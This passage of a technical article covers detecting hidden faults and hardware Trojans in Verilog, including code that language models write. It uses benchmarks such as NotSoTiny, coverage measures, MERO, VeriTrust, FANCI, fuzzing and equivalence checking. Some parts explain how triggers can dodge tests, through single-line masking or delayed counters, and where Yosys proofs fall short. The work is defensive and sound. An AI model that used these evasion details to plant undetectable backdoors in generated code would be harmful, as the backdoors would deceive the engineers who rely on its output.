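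Wang and colleagues encountered this limit when they examined incorrect circuits that had passed CVDP's tests. Exposing one of them would have taken about 90,000 cycles, more than the benchmark's test program could apply.

Internal state can also keep random inputs from reaching most of a circuit. A network interface that discards any packet with a wrong 16-bit checksum accepts about one random packet in 65,536. An 8-bit trigger inside an accepted packet is therefore as hard to hit as a 24-bit one, and 95% detection takes about 50 million packets, compared with 766 without the checksum. Engineers avoid this with constrained random tests, which compute a valid checksum and randomize the rest. This works for rules the engineer knows about, but not for a hidden condition on some internal register.

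### Reaching a fault and observing it

A test can satisfy a circuit trigger and still pass. The FIFO in RTL-Breaker, which silently drops one byte value, is a good example. A test exposes the fault only if all of the following happen:

1. The test writes that byte while the queue has room.
2. It later reads the slot where the byte should be, before a reset or another write to the slot.
3. The testbench compares the byte it gets back with the byte it sent.

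A test that fills the queue, checks the "full" signal and resets the circuit may write the byte several times without noticing anything, because the queue still counts the missing byte. In general, if a test reaches the fault with probability $p$ and a reached fault shows up in a checked output with probability $r$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-pr)^n$$

If a test writes 300 random bytes but reads back a random half of them, $r$ is 0.5 and the chance of missing the fault rises from 31% to 56%. If it reads none back, $r$ is zero and more tests don't help, as with a covert register.

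A testbench can also miss a fault because of how it compares values. In a Verilog simulation, a memory slot holds the unknown value `x` until the circuit first writes to it, so if the faulty FIFO drops a byte on its first pass through the 16 slots, the later read returns `x`. Comparing that value with the expected byte using `!=` also gives `x`, which an `if` statement treats as false, so the checker reports no error. A checker that uses the stricter operator `!==` reports the mismatch.

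Sometimes the payload acts and the output happens to be right anyway, as with the faulty arbiter in two of the four turns.

### What coverage measures

Engineers usually use the simulator to record which parts of the code ran, rather than work out these probabilities. The common measures are percentages. For example, *AgentDV* (2026) defines line coverage as the number of lines that ran divided by the number that could have run. The table applies five such measures to the counter from 0 to 9 in the first section.

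| Measure | What it counts | What full coverage means for the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Lines that ran at least once | Both assignments to `count` ran |
| Branch | Outcomes of each `if` or `case` | `reset \|\| last` was true at one clock edge and false at another |
| Condition | Values of each part of a compound condition | `reset` and `last` each made it true without the other |
| Toggle | Bits that changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 | The top bit of `count` rose at 8 and fell at the return to 0 |
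| State machine | States entered and moves between them | `count` took all ten values in order, if the tool treats it as a state |

A low score is useful because it points to code that the test never exercised. Consider an adder with two 16-bit inputs that gives the wrong sum when `a` has one particular value:

```verilog
always @* begin
  sum = a + b;
  if (a == 16'd40321)
    sum = 16'd0;
end
```

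The adder has a 98.5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. But if it passes, the coverage report will show that the line under the `if` never ran. An engineer who looks at that line will see at once that an adder has no use for it.

The same function also fits on one line:

```verilog
assign sum = (a + b) & {16{a != 16'd40321}};
```

The expression in braces makes 16 copies of the comparison's result, so the sum passes through unchanged unless `a` has the bad value. The line contains no branch and runs in the first test, so line and branch coverage are both 100%, although the test has never triggered the fault. Condition coverage can still reveal it if the tool examines comparisons inside assignments, because this comparison has never been false. Toggle coverage of the synthesized netlist can also reveal it, because the comparison has its own wire there, which has never changed. This is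 a good reason to collect several measures and to look at the gates as well as the source code.

A high coverage score proves much less than a low one. Setting every bit of `a` to 0, then to 1, then back to 0 gives the input full toggle coverage with only two of its 65,536 values. The standard measures mostly look at one line, bit or condition at a time, while a rare trigger is usually a combination. Functional coverage can include combinations. *UVMarvel* (2026) describes it as tracking user-defined scenarios, transactions and state combinations, so somebody has to think of the scenario first. For the FIFO, an engineer could require the test to write every byte value and read it back, and a test that did so would find the fault.

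*AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng et al., 2025) gives an example of using coverage to guide a test. A language model wrote a Python version of a machine with four states, A to D, and test inputs for it. The inputs 1, 1, 0 covered 60% of the Python code. When the researchers reported the missing lines, the model extended the series to 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which enters all four states. But each state can receive a 0 or a 1, and the longer series misses two of these eight cases, a 0 in state A and a 1 in state D. It would probably still meet the researchers' threshold of 85% line coverage, since each missing case is a single line of the program.

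Tan and colleagues also measure coverage on the Python version, not on the Verilog that the test will later check. This suits their purpose of correcting ordinary mistakes, but it would not help against tampering, because an extra condition in the Verilog has no counterpart in the Python code and cannot lower the coverage score. To find added logic, engineers have to measure coverage on the generated Verilog.

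Testbenches that differ little in coverage can differ greatly in the faults they find. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) compares testbenches written by a language model with those from a tool that tries every combination of a circuit's control signals. The tool's testbenches had 1.9 percentage points more line coverage and 10.4 points more toggle coverage. In 236 of roughly 3,000 verdicts, only the tool's testbench was right, and in 193 of those the language model's testbench had passed an incorrect circuit.

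### NotSoTiny

The most striking evidence on how much a testbench can miss comes from *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark uses circuits from Tiny Tapeout, an educational program that puts many people's small designs on shared chips. The researchers collected 1,572 projects, discarded incomplete ones, and made tasks by removing one module at a time. The model sees the rest of the project and has to write the missing module. After removing near-duplicates and tasks that their checking script could not handle, the researchers had 1,114 tasks. These average 118 lines of code, compared with about 17 in VerilogEval.

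The researchers planned to use each project's own testbench to judge the answers. They tried this with three models and found that 95–97% of the code that compiled also passed. On CVDP, by contrast, more than half of the code that compiled failed. They then switched to equivalence checking, which tries to prove that the generated module and the original give the same outputs for all inputs. They tested 11 openly available models this way, including these five:

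| Model | Code that compiled | Code proved equivalent | Equivalent share of compiling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 23.4% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 14.7% | 24% |

The best models reached about 20–23%, and only about a quarter of their compiling code was equivalent to the original. If the testbench results for three models are typical, roughly 70 of every 100 compiled modules passed the project's tests but were not equivalent to the original.

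Ghorab and colleagues then combined the line, condition, branch, toggle and state-machine coverage of each project's testbenches into one score, and the median was about 67%. The word `assert`, which marks a check in these tests, appeared a median of once per project in the test files. Only about 26% of the projects had more than one check and at least 80% coverage. In most of these projects, a Trojan in a plain `if` statement would not need to be disguised to pass the tests, because they never run large parts of the circuit and compare almost no results with expected values.

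Counting `assert` statements gives only a rough measure of how much a testbench checks. The count can understate the checking, because a single check inside a loop can run thousands of times and a project may do its checking in some other way. It can also overstate it, because a check of the whole project may involve outputs that the missing module barely affects, and then almost any module that compiles will pass.

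The gap between 95% and 25% overstates what a normal testbench misses, because these were mostly small educational projects with unusually weak testbenches. The models also had no specification and had to infer what the missing module did from the code around it, which makes wrong answers more common. In addition, a module can differ from the original without harming the project, for instance on inputs that the surrounding code never sends.

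A failed proof doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong. When the researchers checked each original module against itself, their script succeeded for only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks, so they kept only those in the benchmark. Even in these tasks, the script might still fail to verify a correct module written in a different style. Many failures were also only partial. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-Coder's answers matched about two thirds of the original logic.

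The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. A newer release of the benchmark, *NotSoTiny 26 07*, has 1,146 tasks from more recent chips, but its dataset page lists no model scores. Better models would probably narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, but these testbenches would still be no better at catching a deliberate mistake.

Weak project tests also occur outside Tiny Tapeout. *VeriBugBench* (2026), which collects open-source Verilog projects for debugging research, found that some of the projects' testbenches test only normal operations or repeat a narrow pattern of inputs. Yet *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) relies on such testbenches to check whole projects and uses equivalence checking mainly for single modules.

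### The inputs that the main benchmarks use

VerilogEval's tests are considerably better than Tiny Tapeout's, at least at observing faults. Liu and colleagues compare a circuit's outputs with those of a reference design at clock edges, or whenever an input changes if the circuit has no memory, so any wrong output at those moments counts against the circuit. The tests' weak point is that they may not try the inputs that trigger a fault. Two of the testbenches that *CktFormalizer* examines compare 436 and 1,003 samples.

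A few hundred random inputs are enough for most of the tasks, because the circuits are small. *VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) describes the benchmark's second version as dominated by short teaching modules, and adds 53 larger tasks, including communication interfaces and queues. A module with four input bits and no memory has only 16 possible inputs, so a few hundred random ones nearly always include them all. For a module with a 32-bit input, the same number of tests covers only a tiny fraction of the more than four billion possible values.

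*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) points out that VerilogEval uses a fixed set of test inputs. If a model attempts a task ten times, the testbench applies the same inputs to all ten circuits. The extra attempts give a better estimate of how often the model passes, but if a trigger value is missing from the set, none of the ten runs will test it.

RTLLM's testbenches check circuits against lists of test cases, each with input values and the correct outputs. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *RTLLM* that they sample "a reasonable number" of cases because trying all of them would make the test files unmanageable, and that passing does not prove a circuit fully correct. Some of the tests also miss faults that affect far more than rare inputs. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) planted small faults in the reference designs of RTLLM's second version and found that the testbench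 for an 8-bit adder passed a circuit with its sum inverted.

CVDP's tests also miss faults that are easy to trigger. Wang and colleagues took 34 wrong circuits that had passed these tests and tried to write a short additional test to expose the fault in each. They succeeded for 25, with tests of 3 to 39 clock cycles. Five others needed features that their method did not support, such as a second clock, and in two cases the benchmark's test program was faulty. Of the remaining two, one was the circuit that needed 90,000 cycles, and the other depended on an input that the test program could not control. Most of the missed faults were therefore not rare in the sense of the table above. The original tests missed them because they did not include the short input sequences that trigger them.

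## Searching for logic that almost never acts

An engineer who doesn't know what a circuit's trigger is can't write a test for it. But the trigger must be made of gates, and in a circuit that passes its tests, those gates hardly ever do anything. Several methods look for such gates, either to aim new tests at them or to show them to a person. Most of these methods come from research on Trojans that an untrusted factory or supplier might add to a chip.

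### Aiming tests at rare signals

A trigger can combine several internal signals, each of which rarely takes the required value. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, generate tests that produce these rare values often, in the hope that some test will produce all of them at once. Their method works on a netlist:

1. Simulate the circuit on many random inputs (they used 100,000) and record how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1.
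2. List every signal that takes one of its two values at most 20% of the time. That is its rare value.
3. Count how many rare values each input in a random pool produces, and start with the input that produces the most.
4. Flip the bits of that input one at a time. Keep a flip only if it increases the number of rare values, counting only signals that still need more.
5. Add the refined input to the test set if it helps at least one such signal, then go on to the next input. Stop when every listed signal has taken its rare value $N$ times.

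Most of their experiments used $N = 1{,}000$. To see why repetition helps, suppose a trigger needs $q$ independent signals to take their rare values together, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_q$. Whenever the first signal takes its rare value, the others do so too with probability $p_2 \cdots p_q$. A random test set in which the first signal does this $N$ times will therefore satisfy the trigger about

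$$S \approx N\, p_2\, p_3 \cdots p_q$$

times. If every probability is 0.1 and $N$ is 1,000, a two-signal trigger occurs about 100 times and a four-signal trigger about once.

The bit flips improve on this because they make several rare values occur in the same test. For example, a circuit that recognizes one particular 8-bit value might have two gates that each check four of the bits and a third gate that combines their results. A random input has a 1 in 256 chance of matching. Each of the first two gates outputs 1 for only one input in 16, so both are on the rare list.

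Suppose the method refines a random input. If a half has one wrong bit, flipping that bit turns on the half's gate, and the method keeps the flip. If a half has two or more wrong bits, no single flip turns on the gate, so the half stays wrong. Of the 16 possible settings of a half, one is already right and four have one wrong bit, so a half is right after refinement with probability 5/16. Both halves are right with probability 25/256, or about 1 in 10.

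The gain grows with the width of the value. For a 32-bit value checked in eight groups of four, the chance per refined input is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{16}\right)^8 \approx \frac{1}{11{,}000}$$

compared with 1 in 4.3 billion for a random input. This assumes that synthesis leaves a separate gate for each group of four bits, and that no other rare signals compete for the same inputs. Real circuits are messier, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

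Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on eight standard benchmark circuits with about 1,000 to 6,500 signals each. They simulated up to 100,000 random Trojans per circuit, each with a trigger made of rare signals. Triggering a Trojan counted as detecting it only if its wrong value reached a point where a tester could observe it. The table shows averages over the eight circuits.

| Test set | Two-signal triggers: activated | Detected | Four-signal triggers: activated | Detected |
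|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO's test sets contained about 14,500 inputs on average, 85% fewer than the random set. This reduction is its clearest advantage, though it matters more on a factory tester than when simulating a small module. The gain in activated four-signal triggers is less convincing. Most of it comes from one circuit, where the activation rate rose from 48% to 80%, and random inputs did better on two circuits.

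The random set's success also shows that most of these triggers were not very rare. By the calculation in the previous section, 100,000 random tests have a 95% chance of satisfying a condition that holds for one input in 33,000. Coverage fell when the triggers used more signals or rarer signals.

Chakraborty and colleagues also inserted Trojans into three of the circuits with a 32-state counter that advanced whenever a two-signal condition held. MERO activated 92.6% of these Trojans, compared with 82.3% for the random inputs.

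MERO starts from a trusted netlist because it targets Trojans added later. An engineer checking generated code usually has only the suspect circuit. Running MERO on that circuit could even help, since the rare list would then include the trigger's own gates, as in the 32-bit example. But the engineer would still need a reference design or another source of correct outputs, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not try this use.

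### Logic that the tests never needed

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, get more out of the tests that engineers already have. Their algorithm, unused circuit identification, looks for logic that a plain wire could replace without changing the result of any test. The faulty adder from the previous section, written on three lines, is a simple example:

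```verilog
assign normal = a + b;
assign match  = (a == 16'd40321);
assign sum    = match ? 16'd0 : normal;
```

The algorithm first lists the pairs of signals between which data flows. Here these are `a` and `normal`, `b` and `normal`, `a` and `sum`, `b` and `sum`, and `normal` and `sum`. It then runs the tests and drops each pair whose values ever differ. If the first test sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 4, `normal` and `sum` are both 7, and only that pair remains. It stays on the list unless a test sets `a` to 40321. If it is still there at the end, the engineer can see that the choice between `normal` and zero never affected `sum` in the tests.

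Hicks and colleagues planted three attacks in Leon3, an open processor design, and the algorithm flagged all three. One attack gave ordinary programs the operating system's privileges, one redirected memory accesses, and one let an attacker start hidden code.

This method works only if the designer arranged the gates so that some signal carries the correct value separately from the altered one. *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) removes this dependence by looking at what a signal computes. For each output and each register input, the tool treats the results as unknown in cases that no test exercised. It then checks whether any of the signal's inputs can be dropped without changing the known results. Such an input may exist only to trigger a Trojan.

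In the faulty adder, this check works on the lowest bit of `sum`, which should depend only on the lowest bits of `a` and `b`. In this adder, it also depends on the other 15 bits of `a`, because the comparison uses them. If no test has set `a` to 40321, the tool ignores that case and finds that the two lowest bits are enough to compute the result. This makes the other 15 bits redundant, however the designer arranged the gates.

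Zhang and colleagues inserted 33 Trojans from earlier publications into an open system-on-chip and ran the 17 test programs supplied with it. VeriTrust flagged all 33. The usual coverage measures each missed some, as did unused circuit identification, including four of the nine Trojans inserted at the netlist level. Tracing the signals lengthened the simulation by about 35%. A Trojan counted as found if any part of it appeared among the suspects, so an engineer would still have to recognize it there.

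VeriTrust covers only Trojans with inputs that the normal function doesn't need. It would report nothing for RTL-Breaker's arbiter, because the payload responds to a combination of the four request lines, and a correct arbiter already needs all four to decide each grant. Zhang and colleagues regard changes like this as design bugs that extensive simulation is likely to find. This is reasonable for the arbiter's 16 possible request values, but much less so for a 32-bit input.

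### Inputs with little influence

Waksman and colleagues published FANCI in 2013 as a check that needs no tests at all. It estimates how much influence each input has on each internal wire and flags wires whose inputs have very little. The measure is the control value, the share of settings of the other inputs for which flipping one input changes the wire. For a wire $w$ with $n$ inputs, the control value of input $x$ is

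$$C(x, w) = \frac{\text{settings of the other inputs for which flipping } x \text{ changes } w}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Suppose a wire is 1 only when an 8-bit signal equals 167. Flipping the lowest bit changes the wire only if the other seven bits match, which they do in one of their $2^7$ settings. The lowest bit therefore has a control value of $1/128$, as do the other seven. Each input of a two-input AND gate has a control value of $1/2$. For the 16-bit comparison in the faulty adder, each bit's control value is $1/32{,}768$.

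A wire with 40 inputs would need a table of about a trillion rows, so FANCI samples the rows instead of listing them all. It doesn't use a testbench, so its results don't depend on how thorough the testbench is. But a comparison in a Trojan has the same control value as one in an ordinary address decoder, which also checks for a particular number. *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution* (Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) criticizes FANCI for its many false alarms.

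Later researchers built Trojans that evade FANCI, VeriTrust and unused circuit identification, so a circuit may contain a Trojan even if these methods flag nothing.

### Solving for the input that reaches a branch

When tests have never taken a branch in the code, concolic testing can try to work out which input would reach it. It alternates between concrete simulation, which uses actual values, and symbolic reasoning, which treats the inputs as unknowns.

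The tool simulates the circuit on some input and records the branches it takes. Each branch puts a condition on the input. The tool then reverses one of these conditions and uses a constraint solver to look for an input that satisfies the new set of conditions. If the solver finds one, the next simulation uses it and takes the other branch. Otherwise, the tool reverses a different condition.

In the version of the faulty adder with an `if` statement, a first run with `a` set to 3 records the condition that `a` is not 40321. Reversing that condition requires `a` to equal 40321, which the solver can satisfy immediately. The solver can also find a triggering packet for the network interface that rejects packets with a wrong checksum, because it can choose the trigger byte and a matching checksum together.

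Ahmed and colleagues apply this method to Trojans in Verilog. They first simulate the design to find the branches it rarely takes, and use these as targets. They also rewrite rare assignments as `if` statements, so that a condition hidden in a single line becomes a branch the tool can target. They argue that a trigger must affect some part of the design, so covering every rare branch and assignment should activate the Trojan. The tool steers each search towards its target instead of exploring all branches equally. They report that, in large benchmark designs, the resulting tests activated Trojans that were hard to reach by other means.

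Long sequences are harder because a fault that appears a million cycles after a reset could require the solver to reason about conditions in each of those cycles. Witharana, Jayasena and Mishra say in *Incremental Concolic Testing of Register-Transfer Level Designs* that ordinary concolic testing fails on branches that are hard to activate. They replace such a condition with a sequence of easier events and solve for them one at a time.

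### Fuzzing with coverage feedback

Fuzzing also makes progress in steps, but without a solver. A fuzzer makes small random changes to earlier inputs and runs the results. *TurboFuzz* (2025) describes how most current fuzzers use coverage to guide these changes, a technique from software testing. If an input covers something new, the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. Hardware fuzzers often treat a multiplexer, which selects between signals, as the equivalent of a branch in software.

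Coverage feedback helps a fuzzer greatly with some rare triggers and hardly at all with others. For example, a backdoor might trigger on four specific bytes in consecutive cycles, using a small state machine that advances after each correct byte. If the fuzzer treats each new state as progress and changes only the next byte, it needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly a thousand in all. But if the circuit compares all 32 bits in a single step, the fuzzer cannot distinguish an input with 31 correct bits from one with none unless it also observes signals inside the comparison.

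*Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) gives some evidence that the feedback works. The researchers searched two open-source processors for cases in which the hardware leaks more information than its specification allows. They measured coverage by how far the internal states of two copies of a processor diverged. Feedback increased total coverage on the processors, and in BOOM, the more complex of the two, higher coverage coincided with the discovery of more leaks. Nobody had planted these flaws, so the result doesn't show how well fuzzing finds Trojans.

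Speed is a problem because a fuzzer has to run many inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing, cites an estimate that simulating a processor's RTL is 79 times slower than simulating only its instructions. TurboFuzz runs the whole fuzzer on programmable hardware for this reason. *SoK* also finds that papers often leave out experimental details needed to compare tools. Some coverage measures track only registers that control multiplexers, so they miss faults such as illegal access through the debug port.

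Fuzzing needs little compute, and concolic testing uses a solver that can find inputs that satisfy an exact comparison. *FuCE* (2021) combines them to look for Trojans in designs that engineers write in a software-like language and then translate into hardware. It found Trojans faster and with fewer tests than earlier tools. *Scalable Test Generation to Trigger Rare Targets in High-Level Synthesizable IPs* (2024) reports similar gains for designs that run on rented programmable chips. These results may not hold for Verilog, where many blocks act at the same time.

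Somebody has to know the correct output, whichever method produces the input. Processor fuzzers can often compare the hardware with a software model of the processor's instructions, but a generated queue or arbiter has no such model unless an engineer writes one.

### Processors with a hidden design

A company that buys a finished processor can't list the processor's rare signals because it doesn't have the netlist. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare events in an open processor and then tries to cause the same events in the purchased one. Processors with the same instruction set share many of these events, such as a misaligned memory access or an arithmetic overflow.

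The researchers ran standard benchmark programs on an OpenRISC processor and recorded how often its internal signals were active. They traced the rarely active signals back through the code, and a language model described the event behind each one. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote test programs to cause these events. If a program failed to compile, ran too long or didn't cause its event, the model received the error and tried again.

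Hasan and colleagues needed to see inside the target processors to measure the results, so they used two other open designs in place of hidden ones. Marocchino has the same instruction set as the original but a different internal structure. PicoRV32 has a different instruction set, so a language model converted the assembly code in the tests. The table covers signals that were active at most 5% of the time.

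| Target | Rare events | Events that the tests caused |
|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, instruction fetch | 78 | 62 (79%) |
| Marocchino, instruction decoding | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 85 (79%) |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 (86%) |
| PicoRV32, whole processor | 101 | 86 (85%) |

The tests transferred well between designs, but the 5% limit for rare events is high. An event that happens in one cycle out of 30 counts as rare, although almost any long program would cause it. The paper doesn't report how many of these events the original benchmark programs caused on the two targets, so it is hard to say how much the new tests added.

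A Trojan may also need several events in sequence. For simulated triggers of this kind in Marocchino, coverage ranged from about 60% in the fetch unit to nearly 100% in decoding and arithmetic. Hasan and colleagues measured only whether the tests would activate a trigger. To notice the payload, a buyer would still have to compare the processor's results with correct ones. The tests would also miss rare events in any features that the hidden processor has and the open one lacks, such as memory protection.

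### Legitimate logic that rarely acts

Much of a normal circuit is idle almost all the time. Reset logic may act only once, when the chip starts. Error handling acts only when errors occur, and debug logic only when an engineer connects a debugger. In MERO's eight benchmark circuits, about a quarter of all signals were rare by its definition. Having so many rare signals does little harm when a method uses them only as targets for tests, but it matters much more when the method's output is a list of suspects.

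The experiments on Leon3 show how long such a list can be. The researchers started with the processor's own test programs, then added official tests for its instruction set, and then five tests they wrote to fill gaps. The table shows how many suspicious pairs of signals remained at each stage.

| Planted attack | Before testing | Processor's own tests | With official tests | With five more tests | Pairs belonging to the attack |
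|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher privileges | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory redirection | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Hidden code | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

For each of the three attacks, 38 of the final pairs were false alarms, so a clean Leon3 would presumably produce the same 38. An engineer therefore can't tell from getting such a list whether the processor was attacked, and has to check every entry. Many of the false alarms involved switches between user programs and the operating system, which the tests had exercised too little.

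The five extra tests removed 48 false alarms, more than half of those remaining. This suggests that a practical way to check each suspect is to write a test that activates it and compare the result with the specification. The test will pass and clear the alarm if the logic is legitimate, and can expose the payload if it is malicious. Concolic testing could supply the inputs, and Ahmed and colleagues note that their tool can take its targets from FANCI or VeriTrust.

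With BlueChip, Hicks and colleagues avoid the inspection by disconnecting every suspicious piece of logic. When the processor would have used one, software computes the result instead. Benchmark programs still ran correctly, with an average slowdown of about 0.3% from the software and 1.4% from the changes to the hardware. BlueChip blocked all three attacks, although the system could not continue running after one of them. This works for a processor because software can imitate its instructions, but an arbiter or a queue usually has no software that could take over.

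### Using these methods on model-written code

MERO, unused circuit identification, VeriTrust and COVERT were all evaluated on circuits that people wrote. Of these four, only COVERT used a language model, and the model wrote the tests, not the processor. Ahmed and colleagues likewise evaluated concolic testing on existing benchmark designs. These results don't measure how many Trojans the methods would catch in a model's output, or how many false alarms they would raise.

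Searching generated code is easier in some ways. The engineer has the Verilog, and many generated modules are far smaller than a processor. When the whole module has 50 lines, a short list of suspects is manageable, and the engineer can check which part of the request each one serves. Logic that recognizes a fixed address, for example, may well be needed in a network interface.

Unused circuit identification and VeriTrust both flag logic that the tests leave idle. With weak testbenches like those of the Tiny Tapeout projects, they would probably flag a lot of ordinary logic. FANCI and concolic testing depend less on the project's own tests, so they would probably be the better starting point for such code.

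The way a model writes code could also affect the number of false alarms. Models may add error handling that nobody requested or leave in unnecessary logic. A fair count would need clean code from the same model for comparison, because the 38 false alarms in Leon3 don't reflect how a model writes.

Slow adders and covert registers give these methods little to find, because neither has to wait for a rare condition.

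## Proving equivalence to a reference, and what the proof leaves out

An engineer who has a reference design can use equivalence checking instead of relying on tests to hit a rare trigger. A solver either finds an input on which the generated circuit and the reference differ or proves that none exists. This exposes RTL-Breaker's faulty arbiter almost instantly, but the proof covers only what the engineer chose to compare.

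### Comparing two circuits with a solver

The engineer first joins the circuits into a miter, which gives both the same inputs and compares their outputs. For the part of the arbiter that picks the winner, it looks like this:

```verilog
module arbiter_miter (
  input  [3:0] req,
  input  [1:0] turn,
  output       differ
);
  wire [3:0] g_ref, g_new;
  grant_ref ref_copy (.req(req), .turn(turn), .grant(g_ref));
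  grant_new new_copy (.req(req), .turn(turn), .grant(g_new));
  assign differ = (g_ref != g_new);
endmodule
```

The four bits of `req` are the requests, with requester 3's on the left. YosysHQ's *Formal verification* describes a command that builds such a circuit in Yosys, an open-source suite for synthesis and verification.

The tool then turns every gate into logical conditions. An AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ becomes

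$$(\neg c \lor a) \land (\neg c \lor b) \land (c \lor \neg a \lor \neg b)$$

which holds exactly when $c$ equals $a$ AND $b$. The tool adds the condition that `differ` is 1 and passes everything to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the conditions together. The solver tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

For the faulty arbiter, the solver might first return the request value 1101 with `turn` at 0, where requester 2 wins instead of requester 0. If the engineer excludes that answer and runs the solver again, it returns 1101 with `turn` at 3. Once the engineer excludes both answers, no solution remains, which proves that the circuits agree on the other 62 combinations.

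A wider trigger adds little work to the proof if the trigger is a plain comparison. Suppose a payload acts only when a 64-bit input has one particular value. Random tests would need over a million years to hit that value, but in the proof, requiring the comparison to output 1 fixes all 64 bits at once.

### Circuits with memory

This miter treats `turn` as an input. In the full arbiter, each copy has its own `turn` register, and in many circuits a difference takes several cycles to appear. A bounded check handles this by chaining $n$ copies of the miter, one for each clock cycle, so that the next register values from one copy feed the following one. The first copy starts from reset. If $D_t$ is the value of `differ` in cycle $t$, the solver looks for inputs that make

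$$D_0 \lor D_1 \lor \dots \lor D_{n-1}$$

true. RTL-Breaker's FIFO, which drops one byte value, needs only a write and a later read to go wrong, so a check of a few cycles finds it, and the solver picks the byte. But as the documentation of SymbiYosys, a program that runs Yosys's proof tools, points out, a bounded check covers only the first $n$ cycles.

To cover all later cycles, engineers use k-induction. YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* give its two halves, which for a miter are:

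1. **Base case:** starting from reset, the circuits agree for the first $k$ cycles.
2. **Induction step:** starting from any state at all, if the circuits agree for $k$ cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one.

If the base case and the induction step both hold, the circuits match in every cycle from reset onward. If the base case fails, the solver has found a real difference that can occur after reset. A failed induction step may not show a real difference, because the solver can start from a state that the circuit never reaches.

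Two identical copies of the counter from 0 to 9 show how this happens. If the miter compares `count`, then $k = 1$ is enough, since equal counts lead to equal counts. If it compares only `last`, which is 1 when the count is 9, the solver can start one copy at 10 and the other at 11, values that neither copy ever holds in normal use. Both count up to 15 and wrap to 0, and `last` agrees for 14 cycles, until the second copy reaches 9 one cycle before the first. The induction step fails for every $k$ up to 14 and succeeds at 15. An engineer can avoid the long proof by adding the condition that the two counts are equal, which brings $k$ back to 1.

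For some correct circuits, the induction step doesn't pass at any practical $k$. In YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, a property of a queue passes the base case at depth 20 but fails the induction step, and the tool reports the result as unknown. Another algorithm, PDR, can prove some properties of this kind by finding conditions that rule out the unreachable states. Otherwise, the engineer has to find those conditions.

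### What Yosys's equivalence command proves

Yosys has a separate command, `equiv_induct`, for comparing circuits with memory. It proves only that once the two circuits have produced equal outputs for at least $N$ cycles (4 by default), they will not diverge. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* calls this a "weak definition" of equivalence.

In the source code by Wolf (2012), the command starts from an unrestricted state, and its "base case" checks only whether some state exists in which the circuits agree. It never checks that they agree after reset. YosysHQ's *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient*, a change to Yosys's tests, includes a comment that the command covers only the induction half.

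Suppose two one-bit circuits have no reset input and flip their outputs on every cycle. One powers up at 0 and the other at 1, so their outputs never match. But if the solver starts them in a state where their outputs match, the outputs keep matching, and `equiv_induct` proves the circuits equivalent. An ordinary reset input makes this kind of error easier to catch, because the solver can assert reset after the cycles in which the outputs match, and the circuits then come out of reset with different values.

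YosysHQ recommends combining the command with simulation to gain confidence that the circuits agree for the first $N$ cycles. A bounded check of those cycles is better because it covers every input sequence and so proves the missing base case. The developers fixed this by building a miter and running Yosys's `sat -tempinduct`, which checks both the base case and the induction step.

Ghorab and colleagues used `equiv_induct` with $N = 30$ for NotSoTiny. They describe the command as starting from reset and warn that it may miss faults that take longer than 30 cycles to appear. Its documentation and code suggest that it does not start from reset, and that a late difference would make the induction step fail, so the module would count as wrong. The command could, however, miss an early difference.

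If the full proof fails, the command tries to prove each compared signal separately, still assuming that all of them agreed in the preceding cycles. A signal marked as proven can therefore still be wrong. For example, if a hidden trigger corrupts an internal register and the output goes wrong one cycle later, the command can mark the output as proven and only the register as unproven. An engineer should accept the result only if no signal remains unproven, which `equiv_status -assert` checks.

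### Triggers that wait

The hard case for these methods is a payload that acts a fixed time after reset, such as one that a hidden counter releases after $2^{20}$ (about a million) cycles.

| Check | What success would prove | Result for this payload |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded check of 30 cycles | No difference in the first 30 cycles after reset | Passes |
| k-induction with $k = 30$ | No difference ever | Base case passes, induction step fails |
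| `equiv_induct` with $N = 30$ | No difference after 30 equal cycles | Unproven |

Only the bounded check gives a misleading pass. In the other two, the solver can start with the hidden counter 30 cycles short of its limit, so the circuits agree for 30 cycles and then differ. An engineer used to failed induction steps may dismiss this failure as another one that starts from an unreachable state. The failure trace shows a register that is close to some limit and has no counterpart in the reference. To find out whether the state is reachable, the engineer can read the logic that updates that register, or simulate past the limit if that is practical. For a limit of $2^{40}$ cycles, a simulator running a million cycles a second needs almost 13 days.

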